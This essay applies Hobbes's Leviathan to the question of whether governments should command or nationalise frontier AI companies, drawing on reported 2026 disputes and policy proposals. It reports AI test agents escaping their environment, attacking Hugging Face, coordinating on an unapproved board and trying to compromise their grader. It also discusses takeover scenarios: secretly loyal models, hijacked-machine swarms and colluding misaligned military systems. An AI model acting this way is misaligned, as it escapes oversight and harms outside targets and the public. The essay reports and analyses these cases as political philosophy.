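# Hobbes and the control of frontier AI: should the state absorb AI firms, or should we fear a state that commands them?

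## Hobbes's sovereign and the AI firms in question

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was a philosopher who lived through the English Civil War and built a theory of the state around the need to avoid another. In his main book, *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people can live in peace only if they all submit to one final authority, a person or an assembly that no other human authority may judge. He calls this authority the sovereign, and the state it represents a commonwealth. The theory bears on a current dispute over artificial intelligence, because a few private companies now build systems that governments want, and the two do not always agree on what the systems are for.

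Suppose a country's defence ministry wants to use a company's very capable AI system for surveillance, but the company's terms forbid that use and the company refuses to change them. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US government entered a dispute of roughly this kind in 2026.) The ministry thinks the country's safety depends on the system, while the company thinks the use is dangerous or wrong. Both may be sincere, and each may know something the other does not, but somebody's judgement has to prevail because the system will either run on the ministry's task or not. Some people conclude that it must be the government's, and that governments should own such companies or at least firmly command them. Others fear a state that controls such systems more than they fear any company. Hobbes has a definite answer, though critics can challenge each step of his argument for it.

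### From equality to war

Hobbes's argument starts in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* with the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in body and mind, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time, and he takes the fact that nearly every man is content with his own share of wisdom as evidence that it is evenly distributed. The equality that matters for the argument is that everyone is vulnerable to others. This is an empirical premise, and if some party were so strong that no conspiracy could reach it, the first step of the argument would fail.

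Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Even peaceable people may strike first out of distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. Someone who plants and builds must expect others to join forces and take the harvest, and perhaps his life, and the invader then faces the same danger from the next one. For Hobbes, the most reasonable protection is anticipation, which means mastering other people by force or trickery until nobody remains who could threaten you. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Even a few of them are enough to make modest people seek mastery too, because anyone who only defends himself will in time lose to them.

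Hobbes adds two other causes of quarrel to diffidence: competition for gain and the pursuit of glory. Where no common power stands over the parties (the condition that later writers call the state of nature), these causes produce war. War, in his sense, lasts as long as the parties are willing to fight, even if nobody is fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. During such a war there is no place for industry, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce, and life is "nasty, brutish, and short". He reminds readers who doubt this that they lock their doors at night, and their chests even inside their own houses, although they have laws and armed officers to protect them. Hobbes does not believe that the whole world ever lived this way, but he thinks that kings live this way towards one another, with forts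 and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring kingdoms. Their subjects escape the worst of it because that watchfulness protects their work.

### Covenants and the sword

The obvious way out is an agreement to stop. Hobbes says people have reason to make one, but something must make them keep it. As he writes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He then rejects three weaker arrangements. A small alliance gives no security, because among small numbers a slight addition to one side decides the outcome and so encourages attack. How many allies are enough depends on the enemy they fear. A great multitude is no safer if its members each follow their own judgement about how to use the common strength, because they get in one another's way. A single command that lasts for only one war dissolves afterwards,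 when the allies no longer share an enemy. Hobbes grants that bees and ants live together without a common power, but says they do not compete for honour or think they see faults in how others run their common business.

The remaining option is for people to confer all their power and strength on one man or one assembly, by a covenant of everyone with everyone. Each tells every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to this man or assembly and authorises all his actions, "on this condition, that thou give up thy right to him" and authorise them too. For Hobbes, to authorise actions is to own them, so every subject counts as the author of what the sovereign does for the common peace and safety. The crowd becomes one person because one person or assembly now represents it. With everyone's strength, the sovereign can use terror to hold them to peace at home and mutual aid against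 enemies abroad. In the old-spelling text, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, this terror enables the sovereign to "forme the wills" of the subjects, where the modernised text prints "perform the wills". "Forme" fits the mention of terror better and is also more alarming.

The sovereign promises its subjects nothing. Hobbes gives two reasons in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*. Before the covenant the multitude is not yet one person, so a future ruler has no single party to contract with. If he contracted with each man separately, and some later accused him of a breach while others denied it, no judge could settle the matter and "it returns therefore to the Sword again". Subjects therefore cannot depose the sovereign for breaking its word. They cannot accuse it of injustice either, since they have authorised its acts, though Hobbes allows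 that it may commit iniquity. The sovereign also judges what peace and defence require, because Hobbes holds that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means. Sovereignty must be undivided, meaning that the powers needed for that end must stay together. The clearest example is command of the militia, his word for the armed force of the state.

In theory, this settles the opening case. The company and the ministry disagree about a means of defence, and Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to judge such matters, whether or not it judges well. Showing that the ministry has overrated the system, or that surveillance will do harm, does not change the answer.

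Hobbes acknowledges the objection that such a ruler's subjects are exposed to his lusts and passions. He replies that the worst any government can do to the people in general is "scarce sensible" next to the miseries of a civil war. He adds that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's own strength consists in theirs. The argument depends heavily on the comparison with civil war, but Hobbes makes little effort to weigh the two harms. His point about rulers' strength is a factual claim about where power comes from, and it was reasonable to believe in 1651.

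### The diseases of a commonwealth

The passage that invites comparison with AI companies comes later, in chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* of a commonwealth, where Hobbes treats the state as a body and goes through its illnesses. He begins with defects of birth. A ruler sometimes accepts less power than peace requires, and when he later takes back what he gave up, the act looks unjust and people rebel. Next come poisonous doctrines, among them:

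- that every private man is judge of good and evil actions;
- that the sovereign is subject to its own laws;
- that a subject's property excludes even the sovereign's right to it;
- that sovereign power may be divided.

Hobbes puts churches that claim an authority to rival the state's in the same group, and compares them to epilepsy. He also includes "mixed" government, in which one body raises the money, another commands the forces, and the laws need the consent of several. He knows of no disease that matches it exactly, but compares it to a man he once saw with another man growing out of his side.

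Hobbes places private economic power among the dangers he calls "not so great", after those he considers the greatest and most present. Through monopolies, the commonwealth's treasure collects in one or a few private men, as blood collects in the membrane of the breast in a pleurisy. An over-popular subject draws people away from the laws to follow a man whose virtues and designs they do not know. Hobbes's example is Julius Caesar, who won the affections of his army and made himself master of both senate and people. Hobbes also lists a town large enough to supply and pay for a great army by itself and, in the same sentence, the great number of corporations, which he calls "many lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater" and compares to "worms in the entrails of a natural man".

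The line fits frontier AI imperfectly. Hobbes complains about the number of corporations, whereas the leading AI companies are few and large. He also had mainly towns in mind. Hein Jessen (2012), in *The State of the Company*, reads the line as aimed above all at the City of London, which had supported Parliament in the civil war, and notes that Hobbes's own Latin version of the book refers to incorporated towns. Jessen thinks the wording leaves room for other bodies, since Hobbes elsewhere uses "corporation" for a company of merchants. He also takes up the political theorist David Runciman's point that the image makes sense only if a state and a corporation are the same kind of thing at different sizes. That would explain why Hobbes worries about corporations, because something built like a state might come to behave like one.

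Some companies of Hobbes's day held many of the powers of a state. Hein Jessen recounts that charters allowed the great trading companies to wage war, make peace with non-Christians, make laws and build forts within their territory, and in some cases coin money. Hobbes's employer, Lord Cavendish, had large interests in the Virginia Company and in the company that settled Bermuda. Between 1622 and 1624 Hobbes attended many of their meetings, helped draft documents and held shares himself. These companies are a closer precedent for AI firms than an English borough is, although chapter 29 does not name them.

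Other items on the list describe a large AI company better than the worms do: the monopoly, the potent subject, and the town that can pay for its own army. Hobbes also lists the false doctrine about property, which he places in the graver group. By his ranking, a company that declared its model its own property, beyond any claim of the state, would be doing something worse than growing rich.

Hobbes nonetheless accepts lawful companies. In chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*, he compares lawful associations to the muscles of the body and unlawful ones to boils and tumours. A corporation exists by the sovereign's authority, and its letters patent (the written charter) and the general law limit its powers. He objects to merchant companies on economic grounds. Incorporation makes them the only buyers and the only sellers, a "double Monopoly" that lets them set the price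 at home of both what people produce and the foreign goods they need. He would let the merchants act as one body in foreign markets and compete with one another at home, but he does not suggest that the crown should run the business. He is much sterner about private strength. He thinks a man who keeps more servants than his estate requires is raising a faction, and when private men unite their strength for an unknown purpose, he calls the union dangerous to the public even without proof that the purpose is bad.

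### What makes an AI company a power

A frontier AI firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops the most capable general AI models. A general model does many kinds of work, including writing software, looking for security flaws, sorting through documents and talking with the public. There are few such firms because training these models takes specialised chips and more money than most organisations can raise. The firm usually keeps the model on computers it owns or rents, and customers reach it over a network, so the firm can set terms of use, alter the model after the sale, and cut a customer off. An agency that runs its daily work on a hosted model therefore needs the supplier's continuing consent, whereas an army doesn't need the gunmaker's consent to fire rifles it has already received.

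It is less clear whether this amounts to a power in Hobbes's sense. A software company has no soldiers, and the police could quickly occupy its data centres, which stand on some state's territory. It falls far short of the town that could furnish a great army. The case for counting it as a power must be either that the state comes to depend on a capability it cannot quickly replace, or that the capability itself becomes a form of force, for which attacks on computer networks are the nearest example. Dependence is the stronger argument. It also fits Hobbes's remark that people must measure their strength against the enemy they fear, because a domestic firm's refusal will matter more to a government that sees a rival state using such systems.

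### Hobbes, inference and "Hobbesian"

Arguments that apply Hobbes to AI firms combine his words with facts he never knew, so it is easy to attribute to him conclusions he did not reach. Avoiding this requires distinguishing three kinds of claim: what Hobbes wrote, what follows from his premises combined with facts about AI, and what present-day writers call Hobbesian.

Hobbes wrote that the sovereign judges the means of defence. One can infer that a government may therefore overrule an AI company, but the inference depends on the premise that the AI system is a means of defence. These passages do not imply that the government must own the company, since chapter 22 leaves merchants in possession of their companies under a charter.

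*Hobbes Meets the Modern Business Corporation* (Claassen, 2021) is a good example of the looser use of Hobbes's name. Concession theory traces a corporation's legitimacy to a charter that the state grants for public purposes. Many people now think the theory is out of date, because anyone can form a company on private initiative. Claassen proposes a "neo-Hobbesian" version in which companies pursue private ends inside a public framework of authority, and Hobbes's attack on monopoly is a starting point for modern arguments about market failure. This is far from nationalisation, so readers can infer little from the word "Hobbesian" alone about how much control a writer wants.

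The same sorting helps with the company's refusal. Hobbes condemns the doctrine that private men may judge good and evil, and one could quote him against any firm that cites its conscience. But in the same passage he says the doctrine is true "in such cases as are not determined by the law". So a company that declines a sale which no law requires has not usurped the sovereign's authority. Applying Hobbes's exception to an AI contract is an inference, though a short one, and the sovereign can require the sale at any time by making a law. A defence ministry, however, is not the sovereign, because it acts on a commission from someone else. In a country that divides power among a president, a legislature and courts, Hobbes would say that the sovereign is hard to find and that this is the real problem.

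### A ladder of state control

A government has several options between leaving an AI firm alone and taking it over, and they differ mainly in what the firm can still refuse.

| Form of control | What the state can do | What the firm can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Buy the system on agreed terms, and sue or leave if the firm breaks them | The sale itself, and any use outside the terms |
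| Licensing | Forbid training or release without a permit, and attach conditions to the permit | To do the licensed work at all |
| Compulsory orders | Require the firm to supply, change or withhold a system, on pain of penalties | Whatever the order does not cover |
| Equity stake | Vote as a shareholder, and choose directors if the stake is large enough | Whatever the other owners can outvote |
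| Full ownership | Appoint the managers and set the firm's aims | Nothing as a company, though its staff can resign |

Subordination means that the state has binding command over what a privately owned firm builds, releases or refuses. Compulsory orders are the clearest form, and licensing counts to the extent that its conditions govern those decisions. Absorption means state ownership, or turning the firm into a public body. A contract is neither subordination nor absorption. A minority stake makes the state a part-owner without giving it command, so a government with a tenth of the shares and no legal power to give orders controls less than one with no shares and a strict licensing law. The order of the ladder is therefore only rough, since ownership and command can increase separately.

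Hobbes's merchant companies were on the licensing rung. Their charters defined what they could do, the law governed everything the charters didn't cover, and the sovereign could punish a serious offence by revoking the charter, a penalty Hobbes calls "capitall" for an artificial body. The company in the opening case is one rung lower, dealing with the state by contract and lawfully able to refuse. A valid compulsory order would end that freedom without changing who owns the company.

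## The case for bringing AI firms under the sovereign

Hobbes thought a sovereign could safely give up some powers, but not command of the militia. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* (Standard Ebooks edition), he lets the sovereign transfer the right to coin money, the wardship of infant heirs and the right to buy first in the markets, because a sovereign without them can still protect its subjects. But a sovereign who transfers the militia "retains the judicature in vain, for want of execution of the laws", since the courts can still give judgments but nobody can be made to obey them.

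Hobbes makes the same argument about two other powers. If the sovereign gives away the power of raising money, the militia is useless, presumably because soldiers expect pay. If it gives away control of doctrines, fear of spirits will drive people to rebel.

Anyone who wants to use this passage against AI firms therefore has something quite specific to prove. It isn't enough that AI is valuable or that its makers are rich, since the same could be true of a private mint. Put as strongly as the text allows, the argument goes like this:

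1. A sovereign may give away a power only if it can still protect its subjects without it.
2. Without command of armed force a sovereign cannot carry out its laws, so it may not give that command away.
3. The most capable AI is becoming a kind of armed force, or something that armed force cannot do without.
4. A firm that can refuse, alter or withdraw such a system has a share in commanding it.
5. So the sovereign must have the last word on what frontier AI firms build, release and refuse.

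Hobbes supplies the premises about sovereignty, but he can't tell us whether AI is becoming a kind of armed force, which is a question about technology. The claim that supplying a system means sharing in command also needs a defence, since an army cannot march without boots and nobody thinks the bootmaker shares in command. A hosted model differs from a boot partly because the supplier can withdraw it later. It is also more like a soldier, since it acts on instructions and its makers train it to refuse some of them. If a firm decides which orders its model will obey, the firm is already doing part of a commander's job.

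This conclusion requires only that the sovereign command AI firms, whoever owns them. Hobbes writes that whoever serves as general of an army, the sovereign is "always generalissimo", so he has no objection to someone else running it from day to day. Whether a government can in practice command a firm that others own is a separate question.

The choice between mint and militia matters even if no government ever seizes anything. Hobbes holds that when a sovereign seems to grant away an essential right, in whatever words, the grant is void unless he renounces the sovereignty itself. By that rule, if an AI system is like a militia, a defence ministry could ignore the supplier's terms of use even after the government had agreed to them by contract. If the system is more like a mint, the terms can bind the ministry.

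### Is frontier AI more like the mint or the militia?

Hobbes tests a power by asking whether the sovereign could still protect its subjects if someone else held it. The sovereign can send soldiers to shut a private mint that debases the coin, but has no one to send against a private general who rebels. Applied to an AI firm, the test is whether the government could still enforce an order against the firm after the firm had switched off its AI systems or turned them against the government.

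In 2026 the United States government plainly still had the power to control its AI firms. The technology analyst Ben Thompson describes the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that February in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (March 2026). OpenAI announced the same day that it would supply models for classified work. The Secretary of War also told every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic. Thompson thinks this order exceeded the law but would have crippled the company, which rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A firm does not command anything like a militia if the government can cripple it by warning off its suppliers.

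Military use alone doesn't change this, because soldiers use many products they could replace. Economic weight doesn't change it either. Futurism (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis that links about 38 percent of US growth in the first nine months of 2025 to spending on AI, a figure some economists dispute. But even a country that depends on a firm for its growth can arrest the firm's directors.

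The leading models are also close substitutes for one another, at least for now. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that the top few companies have stayed within a few months of each other for a couple of years. People will need AI to patch the software flaws that other AI finds, or to police intelligent drones, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. While several firms sell roughly equal models, the state can choose which firm to rely on for protection. But Cotra worries about a feedback loop in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, so that a lead of a few months becomes a very large lead in capability. People might then have to rely on one company's model, such as Claude, for protection against that same model.

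A firm in that position would have two routes to power. It could train its model to serve the firm secretly, then sell it to the police and the army. Or it could keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons. Either route would give the firm the command of armed force that, for Hobbes, makes its holder sovereign. It would also end the equality his theory starts from. Cotra acknowledges that all this depends on how fast the loop runs.

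There is some evidence that AI can act as a force in its own right. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board nobody had approved and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), guesses that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines.

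However, the incident supports only half of the argument. It is good evidence that AI agents can work together to attack real targets, although the damage was small. But OpenAI had not ordered the attack, so it is poor evidence that an AI firm commands an army. If anything, it suggests a militia that obeys no one, and the sovereign would not gain command of the agents by taking command of the firm.

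The choice between mint and militia leaves out another power in chapter 18. Hobbes also makes the sovereign the judge of doctrines, with the power to decide who may speak to multitudes and who examines books before publication. Huge numbers of people now put their questions to a handful of chatbots, and Cotra imagines propaganda so persuasive that people would need AI to filter what reaches them. On Hobbes's principles, a firm that shapes the chatbots' answers already holds a power the sovereign must keep, whether or not its models could ever fight. Few of those who want state control of AI firms would want to use this argument, since it would justify censoring newspapers too. But Hobbes puts the militia on the same list, so anyone who relies on him for one power needs to explain why they reject the other.

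The argument therefore depends on how capable AI is. Thompson accepts this, and calls it obvious that present models do not rival the US military. But it is hard to know when to act, because a government that waits until a firm is as strong as a militia can no longer give it orders. Hobbes avoids this problem by letting the sovereign do whatever it thinks necessary "beforehand", to prevent trouble as well as to end it. He also makes the sovereign the judge of what is necessary, so the condition about capability no longer limits what the government can do. It could declare any AI firm a future militia, and no court or expert could contradict it. Evidence about a firm's capability could constrain the government only if someone else judged that evidence, which Hobbes does not allow.

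### Arguments from power and arguments from the people

Hobbes argues from power, but present-day writers on state control of AI firms do not always do so. A simple test of how close they come to him is whether their arguments would justify control by a king as well as by an elected president. Hobbes's argument would, because he thinks sovereign power is "the same in whomsoever it be placed".

Thompson's Stratechery article opens with international law, which he calls fake because nobody has the strength to enforce it. He then asks what would follow if Amodei were literally right to compare selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, Thompson argues, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. To the extent that AI reaches that level, Anthropic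 is building a power base that could rival the military, and Thompson sees only two possible outcomes. Either Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei. He says he does not want the company destroyed, but he claims that the United States cannot tolerate an independent power structure that openly seeks to escape its control.

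Thompson's argument resembles Hobbes's but leaves out the covenant, by which subjects authorise the sovereign and therefore owe it obedience. Thompson argues instead that the side with the guns will get its way and that a sensible company should recognise this. That is plausible as a prediction about states, but it gives Anthropic only a prudent reason to obey, and that reason would disappear if the company grew strong enough to resist.

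Thompson's argument is also hard to reconcile with his liking for open models, which anyone can download and run. He thinks the best defence against AI is more AI, so spreading it widely makes people safer. Hardly anyone would say that spreading nuclear weapons does the same. He could answer that no single firm becomes a power if everybody has the models, but this remedy for an independent power structure scatters the capability, whereas Hobbes wanted to gather everyone's strength in one place.

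Thompson quotes a different argument by Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, but deliberately sets it aside. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He doesn't think careful contract terms can avoid the question, because somebody has to decide what the terms mean. If a company allows autonomous systems for defensive use only, it is unclear whether that covers protecting an asset in the middle of an attack, or stationing a carrier group off the coast of a country that regards the ships as a threat.

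Up to this point Luckey is close to Hobbes, who thought that parties to a dispute without a judge return to fighting. But Luckey wants the government to be the judge because the people can "elect and unelect" it, so his argument would give a king no claim on an AI firm. Hobbes denies that subjects may remove their sovereign at all. Luckey's argument also seems incomplete. Winning an election entitles a government to propose and pass laws, but it is less clear that it entitles a ministry to dictate the terms of a sale that no law requires.

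Conor McGlynn, in Compact (2026), notes that the Secretary of War and Anthropic's Amodei both claimed to be defending American democracy. Amodei conceded that Congress should settle the matter, but said that Congress moves slowly and that his company knew best what its models could reliably do. McGlynn asks who would be sovereign over what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He presumes that Americans would prefer that no institution, public or private, have sweeping control over their lives. Hobbes would reject this third answer to the question of who should decide, because he would expect it to lead to civil war.

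Cotra's fear of a firm that could defy an army is as Hobbesian as anything in Thompson, and she says that private companies should not have the power of nation states, but her remedies are milder. She would require firms to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both. The firms would stay private, and her rules against secret loyalties would apply to "the CEO or anyone else". One reader commented that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding in detail what the models should aim at, though the reader disliked the prospect.

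Such predictions predate the Anthropic dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would not leave superintelligence to a start-up, and he forecast some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relations with its big defence contractors more than outright nationalisation. His reasons concern national security, so the forecast is broadly Hobbesian. The deadline has not passed, but at the end of 2026 there was little evidence for the forecast beyond two steps that fall short of a government project. In June, President Trump floated a partnership with the AI companies, in remarks that Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, treats as support for partial public ownership. In September, the companies signed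 a voluntary accord at the White House.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly remarked during the Anthropic dispute that it might be better if building AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) "were a government project". Futurism also reports that he doubted this was likely on the current course. He gave no reason that would show whether the remark came from fear of a private army or respect for voters. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, warned more bluntly that an industry which threatens white-collar jobs and also snubs the military will bring nationalisation on itself. That is a prediction about political anger, which ministers in a monarchy might well share.

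The most radical proposal comes from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that nobody should leave a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid large sums to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) says the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" that the people must win, and suggests using the Defense Production Act. That Act lets a president compel firms to accept defence orders but does not transfer their shares, so it would give the state less control than Ackerman wants.

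Hobbes's account of property could supply Ackerman with a defence of confiscation. Hobbes argues in chapter 18 that property exists only because the sovereign makes rules about who owns what, so an owner has no claim that the sovereign must respect. But the two mean different things by sovereignty. Ackerman's argument is egalitarian, in that he wants to take power from a few rich men and give it to everyone else. He also complains that the same industry is embedding itself in the security state, so he might not welcome expropriation by that state. Hobbes thinks the people can act as one only through whoever represents them, so for him a seizure by the sitting government would already be the people's act.

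### Firms that cannot trust each other to slow down

Hobbes also gives an argument for a common power that holds even if AI is not a weapon, as long as AI firms distrust one another. A firm that would like more time to make its models safe may still race, like the modest people of chapter 13, if it expects its rivals to use that time to overtake it.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this description fairly well. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Amodei took up the phrase "pacing the frontier", the title of an open letter from July, and argued that all the leading companies should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had exposed how badly models could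 behave. Under his plan, Anthropic would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which it could do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and an agreement with authoritarian governments would follow. Amodei writes that some of the coordination between companies raises legal difficulties and will need government support.

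Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to slow down AI can look like that. Holland & Knight warn that such a pact could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, and that existing exemptions give only partial cover. So the sovereign restricts the covenant that AI firms might make among themselves but has not yet put anything in its place. Hobbes distrusted private leagues and would approve of the restriction, but only because he assumed that the sovereign would then keep the peace itself.

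By the end of November Amodei was asking for a law. He had written in September that regulation works best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", a line that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes in order to attack it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five elements, including required risk assessments and limits on using new models to build their successors. The government could also block training or release if capabilities outran safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, he argues that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Hobbes likewise held that covenants need the sword to enforce them. Amodei's company had been fighting the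 Pentagon nine months earlier, but the two positions are compatible, because he asks for a rule that binds every firm, whereas the Pentagon wanted one firm to give up its terms.

The same report gives two figures that illustrate the effect of distrust. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, while Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days. A firm that feared only the technology would presumably wait just as long whether or not its rivals did. Anthropic may have other reasons for starting small, such as testing the procedure first, but we would expect this gap if the argument from racing is right.

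Firms also seem to scale back voluntary promises when keeping them would hurt their business. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the AI companies for letting evaluators in, but says they have not given the full employee-like access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

Still, firms are freer to hold back than the theory suggests. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, though no law required this. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident. Hobbes's argument in Chapter 13 can explain a firm that holds back for a few weeks more easily than one that does so repeatedly and stays ahead, as Anthropic has so far. A company with a comfortable lead has room to be cautious, so the argument is strongest for the firms just behind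 it.

Critics suspect the companies' motives. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, because giant companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Hobbes shared the worry about monopoly. These objections don't refute the case for a common power, but they are a good reason for the companies not to write the rules. The argument from racing requires only that someone be able to stop every firm at once, and a licensing authority could do that without choosing what the models are for or owning a share of the firms.

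### A race between sovereigns

The argument does not account for competition between states. If distrust makes firms race until a common power restrains them, it should make states race too, and there is no common power over states. A government that took control of every AI firm on its territory would end the race among those firms, but it might then use all their resources to race other states.

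Hobbes knew that his theory had this consequence. *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery* describes watchful kings living "in the state and posture of gladiators". Hobbes proposes no sovereign over them, and he finds this posture bearable because it protects their subjects' work.

That answer holds only if the preparations are fairly safe for the people they protect. A fort on the frontier does not endanger the town it defends, and Hobbes's gladiators control their own swords. But if Amodei is right that AI companies might lose control of what they build, the preparations in an AI race would be dangerous to the country that makes them. Cotra describes an extreme version in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims nobody intended, and might cooperate against both governments.

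Thompson raises a danger that Hobbes would have recognised as anticipation, or striking first out of fear. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes the advanced chips that AI needs. While China depends on those chips, it has a reason to leave Taiwan alone. If the United States cuts China off, and AI turns out to be as powerful as Amodei expects, China's best move may be to destroy the factories so that nobody has that AI. Yet Amodei's plan for American companies to slow down relies on export controls, which would block chip shipments to China so that those companies can keep their lead.

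The American and Chinese governments have so far behaved much as chapter 13 of *Leviathan* would suggest. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The reply in thezvi is that the American lead is large enough to make the Chinese threat manageable, but even if that is true, it only helps the country that is ahead.

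Trump's refusal also weakens the domestic argument, which depends on the firms wanting to slow down and the sovereign helping them do so. In the autumn of 2026 the firms asked for limits, but the president wanted them to move quickly. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws, according to the Ya Libnan reprint. A government with full command of the AI companies could have ordered them to go faster, and under Hobbes's theory they would have had no right to refuse.

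A defender of the argument might answer that states are not exactly like people in the state of nature. Few states are at the frontier of AI, and neither the United States nor China could destroy the other as easily as a person can kill someone who is asleep. These states may be able to keep agreements that a crowd of frightened individuals could not. But there are also few frontier AI firms. If a handful of wary states can restrain themselves without a sovereign, it is harder to insist that a handful of wary companies cannot.

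A government that cannot bind its own AI companies cannot credibly offer to slow down in exchange for a rival's restraint, because the companies could ignore its promise. Some form of national command is therefore necessary for an international slowdown, but not sufficient. The United States and China have taken up the idea of a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much easier to agree on than a slowdown, because each side gains from a warning even if it does not trust the other, while a promise to slow down tempts both to cheat.

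## Whether subordination requires state ownership

A government does not have to buy its AI firms to bind them, since the case for an undivided sovereign requires only that the sovereign command them. This is a middle position between leaving the firms alone and absorbing them. Hobbes supports it better than he supports nationalisation, because in his theory ownership is a relation among subjects that does not include the sovereign.

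### Property and the public estate

In chapter 24 of *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes argues that because property exists only through the sovereign's laws, a subject's title to land is a right to exclude every other subject from it, "and not to exclude their sovereign". The sovereign distributes land for the sake of peace and security, and Hobbes treats any distribution that damages them as void.

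On Hobbes's view, shareholders' property rights in an AI company protect them against rivals, thieves and one another, but not against the sovereign's orders. A government that bought all the shares would gain the right to exclude other investors, but no authority over the models that it did not already have. Nationalisation would therefore be permissible but unnecessary for controlling the company.

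Modern constitutions give governments less freedom than Hobbes gave his sovereign. The United States must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and courts can stop a president who acts without legal authority. A government under such limits may settle for shares when it lacks the statute it wants, because a large shareholder can vote out a manager without anyone passing a law. Hobbes had no reason to consider this use of shares.

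Later in the chapter Hobbes rejects a proposal that resembles a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments that produces income. The commonwealth would keep part of the land and use its yield to pay for peace and defence. Hobbes says this would work if the state's representative were free from human passions. Since no ruler is, setting land aside is "in vain". Sooner or later, he expects, power will fall to someone who is careless with money or who stakes the public stock on a long or costly war. He also thinks no fixed income could be enough, because a state's expenses depend on accidents and on its neighbours' appetites. He cites England, where William the Conqueror reserved lands for himself, yet he and his successors still taxed everyone at will, and the crown's own revenue had become small by Hobbes's day.

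This applies quite well to a fund of AI shares meant to pay for something. A government in a war or a recession would be tempted to sell the shares or borrow against them, perhaps when they were worth least. Norway is a fair counterexample. It has paid oil money into a state fund since 1996, and its governments have mostly kept to a 2001 rule limiting how much they may draw. Hobbes was too pessimistic about what a state can hold on to, though Norway has not had to pay for a long war from its fund.

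This reasoning applies poorly to a company that the state wants for its capabilities. Hobbes is asking whether public land can pay for an army, and he doesn't object in the chapter to the sovereign owning the army's cannon. Land also withstands neglect better. A field that a king ignores for ten years is still a field, but an AI laboratory that falls a year behind has lost much of what made it worth taking. And while a reckless king can lose his land in a war, a reckless government can do great harm by using powerful AI. Hobbes's point about revenue may therefore not apply to an AI company at all, but his point about careless rulers applies more strongly to AI than it did to land.

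### A company with its own army

The English East India Company is the best historical test of whether a state can command a private power without owning it. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia. It also became a government in 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century its armies had around 200,000 men.

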